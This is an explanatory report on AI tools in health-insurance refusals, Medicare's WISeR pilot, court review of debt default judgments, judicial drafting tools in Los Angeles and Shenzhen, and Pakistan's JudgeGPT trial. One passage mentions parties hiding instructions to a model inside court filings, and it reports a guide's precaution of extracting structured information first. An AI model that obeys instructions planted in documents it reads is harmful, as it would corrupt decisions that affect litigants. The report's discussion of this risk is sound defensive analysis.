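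Insurers and their suppliers have been adding software that writes text. In 2024 the IT company Cognizant announced an assistant, built with Google's cloud business, to help health insurers' staff resolve appeals. Allstate, which insures homes and cars, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's models were writing almost all of the emails its staff send about claims, and that a claims agent still checked each one for accuracy. Doctors also use chatbots to write letters asking insurers to reconsider refusals. An appeal may therefore involve two models, one that writes the doctor's request and another that summarises it for the person who decides.

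The share of such drafts left unedited and the rate at which reviewers catch errors in them would come from the insurers' own logs. The public figures instead cover prior authorisation, the process in which a doctor asks before treatment whether the insurer will pay. The federal government has required many health insurers to post these figures since 31 March 2026. InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims* reports that, in some cases, one insurer's share of refusals overturned on appeal is nearly twice another's.

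An overturn rate covers only the refusals someone contested. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the US federal health insurance for older people. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of its refusals in 2023 and won about 82% of those appeals at least in part. The 88% of refusals that nobody appealed may have included many wrong ones or very few. The rates don't separate refusals a model helped to write from the rest, so they don't measure how AI drafting affects decisions.

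### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely used prior authorisation until January 2026, when it began to require approval in advance for more than a dozen procedures in six states. The requirement is part of a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, hired a technology company for each state and invited the companies to use AI. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest effect in the first year, because relatively few patients use these services.

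A qualified clinician must review every refusal, but what the clinician sees is mostly unknown. EFF, the digital rights group that investigated Draft One, sued for the programme's records in March 2026 and later released about 1,000 pages of them, but says that little is known about the companies' AI systems. It is unclear from the records EFF has described whether these systems draft the reasons for a refusal, summarise the patient's records or only score the request.

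Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84% were approved after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests they reviewed, or 22 of every 38.

A 58% overturn rate is much higher than one would expect from doctors who rubber-stamp refusals. But the figure covers one state and a short period, and nobody has said what made the first decision. If AI did, it refused a great deal of care that a doctor thought Medicare should cover. If many requests failed because of missing paperwork that arrived later, the 58% is weak evidence about AI. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 16 remaining refusals were correct.

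Other companies refused more requests. Two of them turned down over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix in Washington state, refused more than it approved. CMS required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its performance. In Ohio, by contrast, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

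The companies have a financial reason to refuse requests, because CMS pays them for care that Medicare ends up not covering. They lose the payment if the patient wins on appeal. CMS also lowers their pay for poor quality scores, which reflect speed and accuracy, but EFF found that the reduction is only 5% to 10%. A company that earned $100 for each of 1,000 refusals would make $100,000, or $90,000 after a 10% penalty. If it could avoid the penalty only by approving 200 of those requests, it would make $80,000. At the maximum penalty, carelessness becomes profitable once it produces about 11% more refusals that stand. CMS can also demand corrections or end a contract, and those threats may matter more than the penalty.

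CMS has used some of that power. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that the agency questioned. Delays may have harmed patients as much as refusals did. One request waited 83 days, although CMS had set a limit of 72 hours for an answer. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous". Federal officials defend prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs.

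Outsiders have had trouble getting figures on refusals. For *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, Think Global Health asked about them, but the founder of Humata, the company for Oklahoma, and a spokesperson for Cohere Health, the company for Texas, both pointed to CMS. Rep. DelBene's office (2026) published a letter from lawmakers asking CMS for the number of approvals, refusals, dismissals and appeals in each state. Those figures would show which companies refuse most. To learn whether the clinicians' review works, CMS would also need to publish how often clinicians reject a refusal that the software proposes, and have independent doctors reread a sample of the refusals that clinicians sign.

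### State laws that require a clinician to decide

Several states have passed laws to keep a clinician in charge of refusals. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

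Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to individually review any refusal based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. A 2025 Texas law bars the firms that review care from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly".

Requiring a doctor's signature would not have stopped Cigna, whose refusals already carried one. The Arizona and California laws also specify what the doctor must do before signing, but neither sets a minimum reading time. A doctor who reads only an AI summary could claim to have considered the patient's history, even though the model chose which parts of it the doctor saw. The Texas wording appears stricter, because a model that recommends refusal and drafts the reasons has arguably made part of the decision, even if a doctor then agrees with every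 word.

These laws also leave out many patients, because state insurance rules generally don't apply to Medicare or to health plans that employers fund themselves. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, argue for stronger legal limits on government use of automated decisions. Until Congress or CMS adopts such limits, the only protection for a Texan in traditional Medicare is the WISeR rule that a clinician must review each refusal.

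## Default judgments and draft rulings in Los Angeles

Medicare's WISeR rule guarantees that a clinician will review each refusal, but not that the review will be good. For one type of court case in Los Angeles, researchers have measured how good human review was before AI was involved. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment in its favor. It may then be able to take the money from the person's wages. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the US, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are usually the only people who might notice a mistake.

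### Four minutes for 55 pages

The court's research attorneys, lawyers who prepare cases for judges, handle up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimated from the attorneys' hours and the number of requests that each case gets four minutes. In that time an attorney has to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages about 55 pages.

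The researchers, most of them at Stanford, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer. Debt buyers purchase unpaid debts from lenders, and California requires them to show that the debt is real, that they own it and that they sued in time. Law students spent an average of 14 minutes checking each file against guidelines that the court's judges and attorneys had helped to write. Three students checked each case independently, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

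They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as an expired time limit. In 10%, the court should have awarded less money. In 32%, the company should have had to correct its paperwork first. The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may issue over a thousand erroneous judgments a year, which fits the middle of that range.

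The court also seems to reject almost no requests for judgment. Among more than 90 cases sampled because a company had requested a judgment, the court turned down none on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. Some errors are less clear. The students agreed only moderately on some requirements, and much of the 32% consists of gaps that a company could fix by amending its complaint.

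### How the Default Assistant works

Worledge and colleagues then built a tool for the attorneys, called the Default Assistant. Nevada's system drafts a whole ruling, but this one gives a recommendation on each legal requirement and leaves the decision to the reviewer. It works in six steps:

1. The team, working with the court, divided the law into seven requirements and each requirement into smaller yes-or-no checks. A case that fails one check fails the whole requirement.
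2. Software turns the scanned file into text and stores each page separately in a searchable form.
3. For each check, the software retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant.
4. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, picks out the quotes and tables needed to decide the check.
5. Software looks for each quote in the original file, replaces the model's version with the exact text and discards anything it can't find.
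6. The model receives only the quotes that passed this test. It writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" with a short explanation that cites them, and the reviewer can click through to the original page.

The fifth step should keep invented quotes from reaching the reviewer, but omissions are harder to rule out. Suppose a company sues in March 2026, and both its complaint and the spreadsheet it attached as evidence give June 2022 as the date of the last payment, which is within the four-year limit. But an account statement on page 40 shows that the last payment was in January 2022, so the company sued two months too late. If the software retrieves the spreadsheet but misses page 40, the model will recommend "Satisfied" and support it with genuine quotes from the complaint and the spreadsheet.

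The design limits this problem. The tool has to find sworn evidence for the date and flags the case if it finds none, so missing the only relevant page causes a false alarm, which a person can clear up. The dangerous files are those with evidence on both sides. Worledge and colleagues report that the software rarely failed to retrieve the relevant pages in the 20 cases they used for development.

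### The trial with law students

To test the tool, the researchers recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session, which began with 80 minutes of training that one of the court's research attorneys helped to design. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the Default Assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, using the case files and the same checklist, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. If a student ran out of time, the software marked the remaining requirements as satisfied.

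Students with the tool judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with about 88% for students without it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. They were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement.

Accuracy can improve because people catch more bad cases or because they reject fewer good ones. Recall is the share of defective cases that the students rejected, and precision is the share of their rejections that were right. Each group completed 204 case reviews:

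| Requirement | Defective cases | Recall without tool | Recall with tool | Precision without tool | Precision with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 91% | 97% | 41% | 57% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% | 34% | 57% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% | 46% | 49% |
| Balance when lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% | 30% | 57% |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 50% | 50% | 12% | 21% |

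None of the cases had a defect in the other two requirements, a sworn declaration and proof that the person agreed to the debt.

Students without the tool caught 67 of the 89 defects, and students with it caught 75. Six of the extra eight involved the requirement that the company not request more than it asked for in its complaint. Worledge and colleagues write that only one or two cases explain the change on that requirement, but the catch rate rose from 61% to 94% of 18 cases, which is an increase from 11 to 17.

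Students caught 13 of the 19 defects in the debtor's address without the tool and 12 with it. A difference of one case is not evidence that the tool made them worse at this, but the tool doesn't seem to have helped them either. They still missed 7 defects with the assistant's citations in front of them.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer wrong rejections. The percentages imply that, across these five requirements, students rejected a valid case about 130 times without the tool and about 70 times with it. That is an improvement, but the court has the opposite problem, because it approves nearly everything. Among defects serious enough to bar judgment, students caught 9 of 11 with the tool and 8 of 11 without it, whereas the court had caught none of the six in its sample. Training, a checklist and a little more time may therefore help debtors more than the AI, and a court could provide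 all three without buying software.

### Wrong recommendations

To measure over-reliance, the researchers took the requirements that the Default Assistant got wrong and checked how students without it had judged them. In a few cases for each requirement, the unaided students were right and the aided students followed the assistant's wrong advice, but the aided students corrected most of its mistakes.

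Students also overturned correct recommendations. The Default Assistant alone was correct about 93% of the time, so about 100 of its 1,428 recommendations were wrong. Students working with it still had about 90 errors in their decisions. If they fixed more than half of the assistant's mistakes, they must have introduced dozens of their own. Human review was therefore only about one percentage point more accurate than accepting every recommendation, and this difference was not statistically significant.

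Even so, the students handled wrong advice much better than the benefits caseworkers in the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, whose accuracy halved when the chatbot was wrong. Both groups spent about 37 seconds on a typical question, but the caseworkers had only the chatbot's suggestion and their own knowledge, while the students could check the quoted evidence. The students' questions were also easier to settle, since a date or an address is either in the file or not. The experiments are too different to tell how much of the gap is due to the citations.

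The Default Assistant's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when Worledge and colleagues replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that suggested a different race or gender. They suggest that the factual questions leave less room for bias than open-ended ones do.

### With the court's own time limit

The students had up to 10 minutes per case but used less, and the court's attorneys average four. The tool saved students 12.8 seconds per requirement, or 25.9%, which implies that those without it took about 49 seconds per requirement, or just under six minutes per case. Students with the tool took a little over four minutes per case, about the court's normal pace. This suggests that attorneys who used the tool and still spent four minutes on each case could do about as well as the aided students.

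The court could instead use the tool to go faster. Cutting four minutes by a quarter would leave three, or less than 15 seconds for each of more than a dozen checks. That is enough time to read a quote but rarely enough to open the page and see what else is on it. Worledge and colleagues expect tighter time limits to hurt unaided reviewers, who might not finish the file, so the tool's advantage could grow. But aided reviewers would also have less time to catch the assistant's mistakes, and the trial did not test this.

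The court's attorneys have often handled hundreds of cases, and judges give them feedback, so they may know where debt buyers tend to make mistakes. They would also use the tool for months, whereas the students used it for one session. An attorney who finds that the tool is right 93% of the time might stop checking it, or might learn that it is weak on addresses and check those more carefully.

Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, and their audit gives them a baseline. If the share of granted judgments with a major defect falls well below 4%, the tool and the attorneys together are protecting people from bad judgments, whether or not cases are decided faster. The study would need far more than 188 cases to detect such a fall.

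### Highlighting the file or summarising it

The Default Assistant directs its users back to the case file, while a summary lets them skip it. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Building a Better Lawyer*. In early 2022 they recruited 206 law students from nine American law schools to read three legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answer questions about them. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary beside the complaint. Others saw the complaint with words highlighted, more darkly where the model had given them more weight in writing the summary. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

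| Help from AI | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 22 minutes on average |
| Summary only | No significant change in time |
| Highlighting only | Under 16 minutes, about 30% less |
| Both | Faster than no help, but slower than highlighting alone |

All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly. They also gave similar opinions on whether the plaintiff should win, wrote explanations of similar length and were equally likely to scroll to the end of the document, so the faster students don't seem to have been careless.

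It is unclear why highlighting helped. Students with highlighting did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted, so it didn't help just by pointing to the answers. The students could easily tell when they had found an answer, and Nielsen and colleagues think they kept looking until they did. The researchers expect that highlighting would have improved accuracy instead of speed under a strict time limit.

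The result for summaries is narrow. The questions asked for details that a one-sentence summary has no room for, such as the state where a debt collector has its address. The researchers also used only summaries that two lawyers had rated fit to publish (58 of the original 100), so the experiment can't show what happens when a summary is wrong. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that summaries might work better for tasks such as finding relevant past cases. Models have improved greatly since 2022, and a good two-page summary of a 300-page file would surely save time.

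The experiment still shows that a tool can speed people up without replacing any of the text they have to read. The Home Office's pilot also suggests this, since some caseworkers said that summaries without references to the transcript saved them little time. Worledge and colleagues' results are consistent with this too, but their tool gave students a verdict, an explanation and citations together. A trial with citations alone would show whether people need the verdict, which is the part most likely to anchor their judgment.

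Checking citations does not catch omissions. In the invented debt case, a reviewer who opens every cited page will still miss page 40, which is not cited. In a related study of the same students, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlighting did not change how the students divided their time between the parts of a complaint. But those students had to answer questions on the whole document, and a busy attorney could read only the highlighted passages.

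### An AI clerk for six judges

In February 2026 the same court began testing a tool that produces much more of the text. Learned Hand, a start-up named after an American judge, makes the tool and sells only to courts. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, once clerked for a federal appeals court. According to LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026), the tool organises case materials, flags misleading statements by lawyers, and drafts orders and bench memos, which advise a judge on how to decide.

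CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) gives the fullest account of the pilot. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges in the civil division and their research attorneys use it to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. California judges often issue a tentative ruling before a hearing, and the parties can then argue against it. The contract is worth about $314,000 and includes a plan for testing the tool in criminal, family and probate cases.

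Riverside County, east of Los Angeles, has a much smaller agreement, worth $10,000. Seven of its attorneys can use the tool, mainly to draft research memos, and the court says they don't use it for tentative rulings. An attorney may catch the model's errors that the judge would miss, but the judge may not know which parts of the memo came from a model.

KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), relaying a Los Angeles Times report, describes a tool that imitates a judge's style using samples of the judge's own writing. Judges must review and edit its drafts. They will spend less time fixing the style, but odd phrasing was one of the clues that led a lawyer to the bad report in the Victorian child protection case, and a draft in the judge's own style would lack that clue.

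The company's main safeguard resembles the Default Assistant's. The company says that every output links to its sources in the case file and that the software checks its work several times. The law students' trial gives some reason to think that links help. They will help least where the ruling depends on judgment, such as how much weight to give a witness, because a judge can use the link to check that the testimony is quoted accurately but not whether it was given the right weight.

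### Live cases or decided ones

The court has given conflicting accounts of how judges are using the tool. A spokesperson told CalMatters that they test it on motions already decided, separately from live cases, and that the court is months or years away from adopting it. But Learned Hand announced in March that the tool would help judges "prepare for and manage cases before them", and the contract allows testing on live cases. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, also described judges using the tool to help draft tentative rulings, though he may have meant practice rulings on old motions. Neither court would tell CalMatters whether the people whose cases are involved know about the testing.

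Testing on decided motions is much safer because the tool cannot affect anyone's case. The court can also compare each draft with a ruling that a judge has already made without AI. *The Michigan Supreme Court Contracts with Learned Hand for Purpose-Built Judicial AI*, a company announcement in National Law Review, describes a similar pilot in which staff compared the tool's work with the court's own work in past cases. The announcement doesn't include the results.

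Such a comparison shows how good the drafts are but not how they affect judges, because a judge who has already denied a motion can't be swayed by a draft that would have granted it. Measuring that effect would take a trial in which judges rule, with and without drafts, on old motions that other judges had decided.

Slayton said the court will evaluate the tool every quarter and won't use it outside the civil division until the court's leaders are comfortable. He didn't say how the evaluation works. A spokesperson later said the tool must meet the standards that apply to law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral, "judge-ready" writing. These are sensible standards for a draft, but a tool could meet them all even if judges stopped checking its work. To detect that, the court would have to measure how many of the tool's errors judges catch.

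### What the parties learn

California's chief justice, Patricia Guerrero, set up a task force on generative AI in May 2024 (California Courts, *Chief Justice Creates Task Force on Use of Generative AI*, 2024). The state's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the courts, now requires courts to adopt a policy before using the technology. CalMatters found that most of the state's superior courts had done so. It also found that about a dozen of the 51 that answered its records requests used AI tools from companies such as LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Microsoft.

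The policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only when generative AI writes an entire document. Judges in the Los Angeles pilot have to edit the drafts, so a judge who follows that instruction never has to disclose the use of AI, even if the edit is one word in a ten-page ruling. By contrast, California requires police to disclose any use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft.

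The courts could defend the difference by arguing that judges don't tell the parties which clerk drafted a ruling, and that a label on every document AI had touched would soon mean very little. The parties can also challenge a tentative ruling at the hearing, unlike an asylum interview summary, which the claimant never sees. But the lawyers have limited time to prepare for that hearing. If they knew that a model had summarised the 400 pages behind the ruling, they could look for what the summary left out.

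### The fear of getting stuck

Some judges in Los Angeles are worried about the tool's future uses. At a luncheon in March 2026, two judges who lead the court's criminal division said it could one day help with petitions under the Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One judge who attended told CalMatters anonymously that the tool could produce tentative decisions on whether a petition goes forward. The judge feared that courts would use the draft as a reference point and "then get stuck to that initial analysis".

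That is a fear of anchoring, and it is strongest at this stage of a petition. A prisoner files the petition directly with the court, which appoints a lawyer only if the case seems to have merit. If the draft recommends denial and the judge agrees, no lawyer will have argued the other side, much as in the debt cases where the defendant never responds.

Klapper and Slayton both denied that the court has plans to use the tool this way. A court spokesperson then confirmed that the contract permits it but said that nothing had begun. Klapper said that his company would have to develop such a feature with the court and test it for bias. He also said that he is more hesitant about criminal cases because people's freedom is at stake. He sounded less cautious in his emails to Riverside, where he proposed starting with a common civil motion and then expanding "quickly once we earn our stripes", and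 named the Racial Justice Act among possible uses.

The Los Angeles contract also covers motions to suppress, in which a defendant asks the judge to exclude evidence as unlawfully obtained. The district attorney, Nathan Hochman, said that these motions and those filed after a conviction concern him most, because a mistake could wrongly imprison or free someone. A motion to suppress could challenge a search like that of the man with the flyers, whom GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended prosecuting. Newer models would probably spot the flaw in that search, but the court would be relying on the tool in the cases where such flaws matter most.

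Klapper argues that working without AI is worse. Courts cannot hire enough people to keep up with their caseloads, he says, so every judge and staff attorney needs an AI clerk. Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, a reply to a justice's column that criticised the tool, makes the same case more emotionally and says trial judges must choose between doing the job well and doing it at all. The debt audit supports this argument better than anything the company has published, because four minutes per case and a thousand or more bad judgments a year are a low standard for an AI tool to beat.

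Klapper also argues that a machine is easier to test for bias than a person. He is right that nobody can give a human judge the same petition a thousand times with different names. But Learned Hand had not published the results of its own bias and accuracy tests when CalMatters reported in May 2026. Since then, neither the company nor the court appears to have published results from the Los Angeles pilot, which is due to run into early 2027.

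Martin (2026) and the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho propose another way to get such evidence in *An AI Playground for the Courts*. They want the courts to run their own secure system for testing the leading models, so that judges can learn what the models do before using them in live cases. It would also let judges try an arrangement that some courts abroad already use, in which the judge decides before the model writes anything.

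## Judges using language models in Shenzhen and Pakistan

In Shenzhen, China, judges decide cases and a model then writes the reasons, an arrangement that Martin and Ho want American judges to be able to try. In Pakistan, researchers gave judges a chatbot and let each judge choose when to use it. Shenzhen's courts have used AI on a far larger scale, but only Pakistan's have taken part in a large randomised trial.

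### How the Shenzhen system works

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which supervises the city's 11 lower courts, completed its AI system in June 2024. The system covers 85 steps in civil, criminal and administrative cases, according to 立法會秘書處's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet from the secretariat of Hong Kong's legislature. It checks whether a new claim meets the filing rules, organises the documents so that the judge can read them faster, and outlines questions for the hearing. It drafts the judgment after the judge has confirmed the key points and chosen the result.

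By March 2025 the system had helped judges read 170,000 case files and draft 160,000 documents. Newsgd, a news site in the surrounding province of Guangdong, reported that judges had used it in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases. A judge surnamed Fu described a long-running loan dispute in which the system flagged inconsistencies in the agreements and interest rates during the trial. Fu questioned the parties about them and resolved the case in a single hearing.

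That help is useful, but it means the judge decides the case after the model has organised the file, though before it drafts the judgment. In an invented example, a man sues his cousin over a loan of 200,000 yuan, and the cousin says he repaid half in cash. The cousin arrives late, interrupts everyone and has no receipt, but page 60 of the file contains a message in which the lender thanks him for "the first half". If the software leaves out that message when it organises the file, the outline for the hearing will probably omit it too. The judge, who is formally the only one making the decision, then rules that the cousin owes the full amount.

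### Reasons for a decision already made

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe the Shenzhen system as arguably the world's first systematic use of a language model to write judicial opinions. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning based on it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect this order to last however good the models become, because the judge, not the model, has to answer for the result.

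Accountability alone doesn't guarantee that officials decide before the model recommends a result. Nevada's referees are also accountable for their rulings, but the model recommends a result first. The same may be true of the tentative rulings that judges are testing in Los Angeles.

Liu and Li's main concern is that the Shenzhen order could amplify a judge's errors and biases by strengthening what the judge already believes. Suppose the judge is 65% sure that the cousin repaid nothing and asks the model for reasons. The model writes three orderly pages about the missing receipt and the burden of proof. If it would have written three equally good pages for the opposite result, the draft is no evidence of who is right, and the judge should still be 65% sure. But after reading such a persuasive draft, the judge may feel 85% sure.

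A draft can be informative if the model sometimes fails to produce good reasons. A judge who asks for a judgment against the cousin and gets a thin, evasive draft might reopen the file. That will happen less often if the model readily argues for bad results, and Liu suggests it does. "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want," he said in HKU Bulletin, a University of Hong Kong magazine (*Technology in the Courtroom*, 2025). He thinks this ease could make judges reflect less.

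Liu and Li tested their argument in an experiment with real judges and describe the evidence as mixed. Their mechanism is plausible, but a court shouldn't treat it as established, or assume that the drafts are harmless if the judge decides first.

### Judges who wrote their reasons first

Liu (2018) studied the same problem before courts had language models. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* reports three experiments on serving Chinese judges. In the first, a stimulus made judges dislike the defendant. Judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by this dislike than judges who decided straight away. In the second, a forced period of deliberation had a similar effect. In the third, delegating the writing of the reasons, as a judge might to a clerk, reinforced the judges' bias.

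The second experiment suggests that writing helps at least partly because it makes a judge think for longer. In the loan case, a judge who has to write the reasons might notice that "he was rude" isn't an acceptable one and go back to the file to look for one that is. A judge who asks the software for reasons gets a judgment that doesn't mention the rudeness, even if the rudeness decided the case.

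China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) reported that the Shenzhen system had cut document preparation from an hour to under five minutes. If judges benefited from working more slowly, the court loses that benefit.

How much they lose is uncertain, because the judges in Liu's first experiment wrote before they decided. In an ordinary court, a judge often forms a view at the hearing and writes the reasons afterwards, when the view may be harder to change and writing may remove less bias than it did in the experiment. The third experiment is closer to what happens in Shenzhen, but the comparison is imperfect because a clerk can tell the judge that the reasons don't hold up. All three experiments concerned dislike of a defendant, so they don't show whether writing helps a judge catch an honest mistake about the law.

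Judges would also keep some of the benefit if they wrote a short note before opening a draft, as Nevada's referees could, especially if the note had to include the strongest fact against the result they chose.

### Rules that Liu helped to write

In May 2026 the Shenzhen court and three research institutions issued a guide to AI agents, software that plans and carries out several steps by itself. Meng Tianyi and Liu himself drafted the guide, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026). They want courts to keep to a fixed pattern in which the judge decides and the agent executes. They warn about judges who skip the fact-finding and legal reasoning and simply order the software to "generate the judgment". They say the software should block such orders, offer no "ruling suggestions" and wait for a person to confirm every key decision.

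These rules would forbid Nevada's system. They are aimed at judges who let the machine decide. They do much less about the problem that concerned Liu and Li, which was a judge who makes a poor decision and then gets good reasons for it from the machine.

One of the security rules also affects which facts reach the model. Because a party could hide instructions to the model in a court filing, 孟 and 刘 say that software should normally extract structured information from the filings before an agent works on them. This is a sensible precaution, but the agent then receives only what the software extracts, which could omit the message on page 60.

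Zhang Jun, president of China's Supreme People's Court, has taken a similar position on responsibility. Caixin Global's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that he told the national legislature in March that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

Liu is one of the few academics to have studied the Shenzhen system, and through his work on the guide he now also helps the court set its rules. His published warnings make it hard to accuse him of promoting the system, but other researchers need to study it too.

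### 744 cases per judge

Judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the Guangdong average. Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* takes these figures from the Shenzhen court's own social media post. The court credits its AI system and says that courts in dozens more Chinese cities will introduce it.

Judges who handle 50% more cases in the same working hours spend about a third less time on each one. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the average falls from about four hours per case to about two hours and 40 minutes, including reading the file, holding the hearing, reaching a decision and writing the judgment. The 55 minutes reportedly saved on documents would account for about two-thirds of that drop. The claims are roughly consistent if judges spend little extra time checking the drafts.

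These figures don't show how much of the increase is due to AI. The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026) reported that courts across China closed 36.2 million cases in 2025, 8.9% more than the year before, so some of Shenzhen's rise may reflect a national trend. Cases per judge also go up if the city has fewer judges or gets more simple disputes. But judges already had the system in the second half of 2024, so comparing the two years could understate its effect.

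The 立法會秘書處 fact sheet gives two more results, but not the method used to calculate them. By March 2025 the average time to close a case had fallen by 38 days and the appeal rate by 24%. Fewer appeals could mean that judges are deciding better or explaining themselves more clearly, or that well-written reasons discourage people from appealing against wrong decisions. If the loan judgment reads convincingly, the cousin may not appeal, especially if he has no lawyer. A court could tell these explanations apart by having other judges review a random sample of files without seeing the original judgments.

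No independent study of the system's effect on judgments seems to exist. The closest is probably Lou's (2025) doctoral thesis, *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness*, which covers AI transcription in Chinese courts and trials without a clerk. Lou found that both made trials more efficient, but transcribing speech is a very different task from writing reasons for a judge.

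Shenzhen's judges use the system in nearly all their civil cases, so few unaided cases are available for comparison. The planned expansion to other cities would allow a better test if those cities started at different times, in random order. Researchers could then compare cities that have the system with those still waiting, on who wins as well as on how quickly cases are decided.

### A chatbot for 1,559 judges

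Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its district courts had about 1.86 million pending cases in 2024. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges, to build a chatbot called JudgeGPT and test it in a randomised trial.

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge types a question, the system searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes by keyword, passes the ten best-matching passages to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. These ten passages may leave out a relevant precedent that uses different words from the question.

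About half of Pakistan's trial judges, 1,559 people from 118 district courts, signed up. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Logins per judge | Prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| Generic training with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 10 | 25 |
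| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | 0 | 0 |

The usage figures are estimates of the difference from the control group. The groups are unequal in size because the academy wanted as many judges as possible to take the targeted course. The course, six 90-minute evening lectures with assignments, covered drafting, summarising and checking the chatbot's sources.

Judges who had access without this training sent only about an eighth as many prompts. Even the trained judges were light users, sending a little over 200 prompts each by week 40, or about five a week. In the survey before the trial, half of the judges said they had decided at least 80 cases in the previous month, so a typical trained judge sent about one prompt for every four cases.

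In a later survey, 55% of the control group said they used GPT or another AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Targeted training raised the share of judges who did so by about 13 percentage points, so the trial compares judges who used more AI with judges who used less.

### What the judges asked for

The researchers classified the chat logs of about 800 judges by task. These are the average shares of a judge's conversations:

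| Request | Share |
|---|---|
| General legal questions | 40% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes and precedents | 12% |
| Which way to rule in a specific case | 8% |
| Summarising a document or answering questions about it | 4% |
| Other | 5% |

Mehmood and colleagues also classified the role that judges gave the chatbot in each prompt. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges wanted information about the law. In about a fifth, they had already decided the result and wanted help with the text, which is the same order of work as in Shenzhen. In another fifth, which the researchers call "substantive AI delegation", judges asked what the decision should be, or asked for reasoning or an order with little guidance beyond the facts. At that rate, a judge who sent 212 prompts would have delegated part of the substance in about 40 of them.

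One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" The training had emphasised that judges were responsible for their own decisions, and most judges in the targeted group presumably knew this. Some of them may only have wanted a second opinion on a decision they had already made, but it is impossible to tell from the logs of what they typed.

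Judges with targeted training used JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text than judges who had only the generic course. They also asked it fewer general legal questions, which they had been warned were especially likely to produce hallucinations. The targeted training also seems to have encouraged judges to decide the case themselves before asking for text.

### Where the 6.3% comes from

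The researchers estimate that a district with a median share of trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have otherwise, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Because Pakistan's court records give only yearly totals for each district, they compared districts rather than individual judges. They calculated the share of each district's judges who were in the first wave of targeted training, which 487 judges began in March 2024, and checked whether districts with a larger share had a bigger increase in resolved cases.

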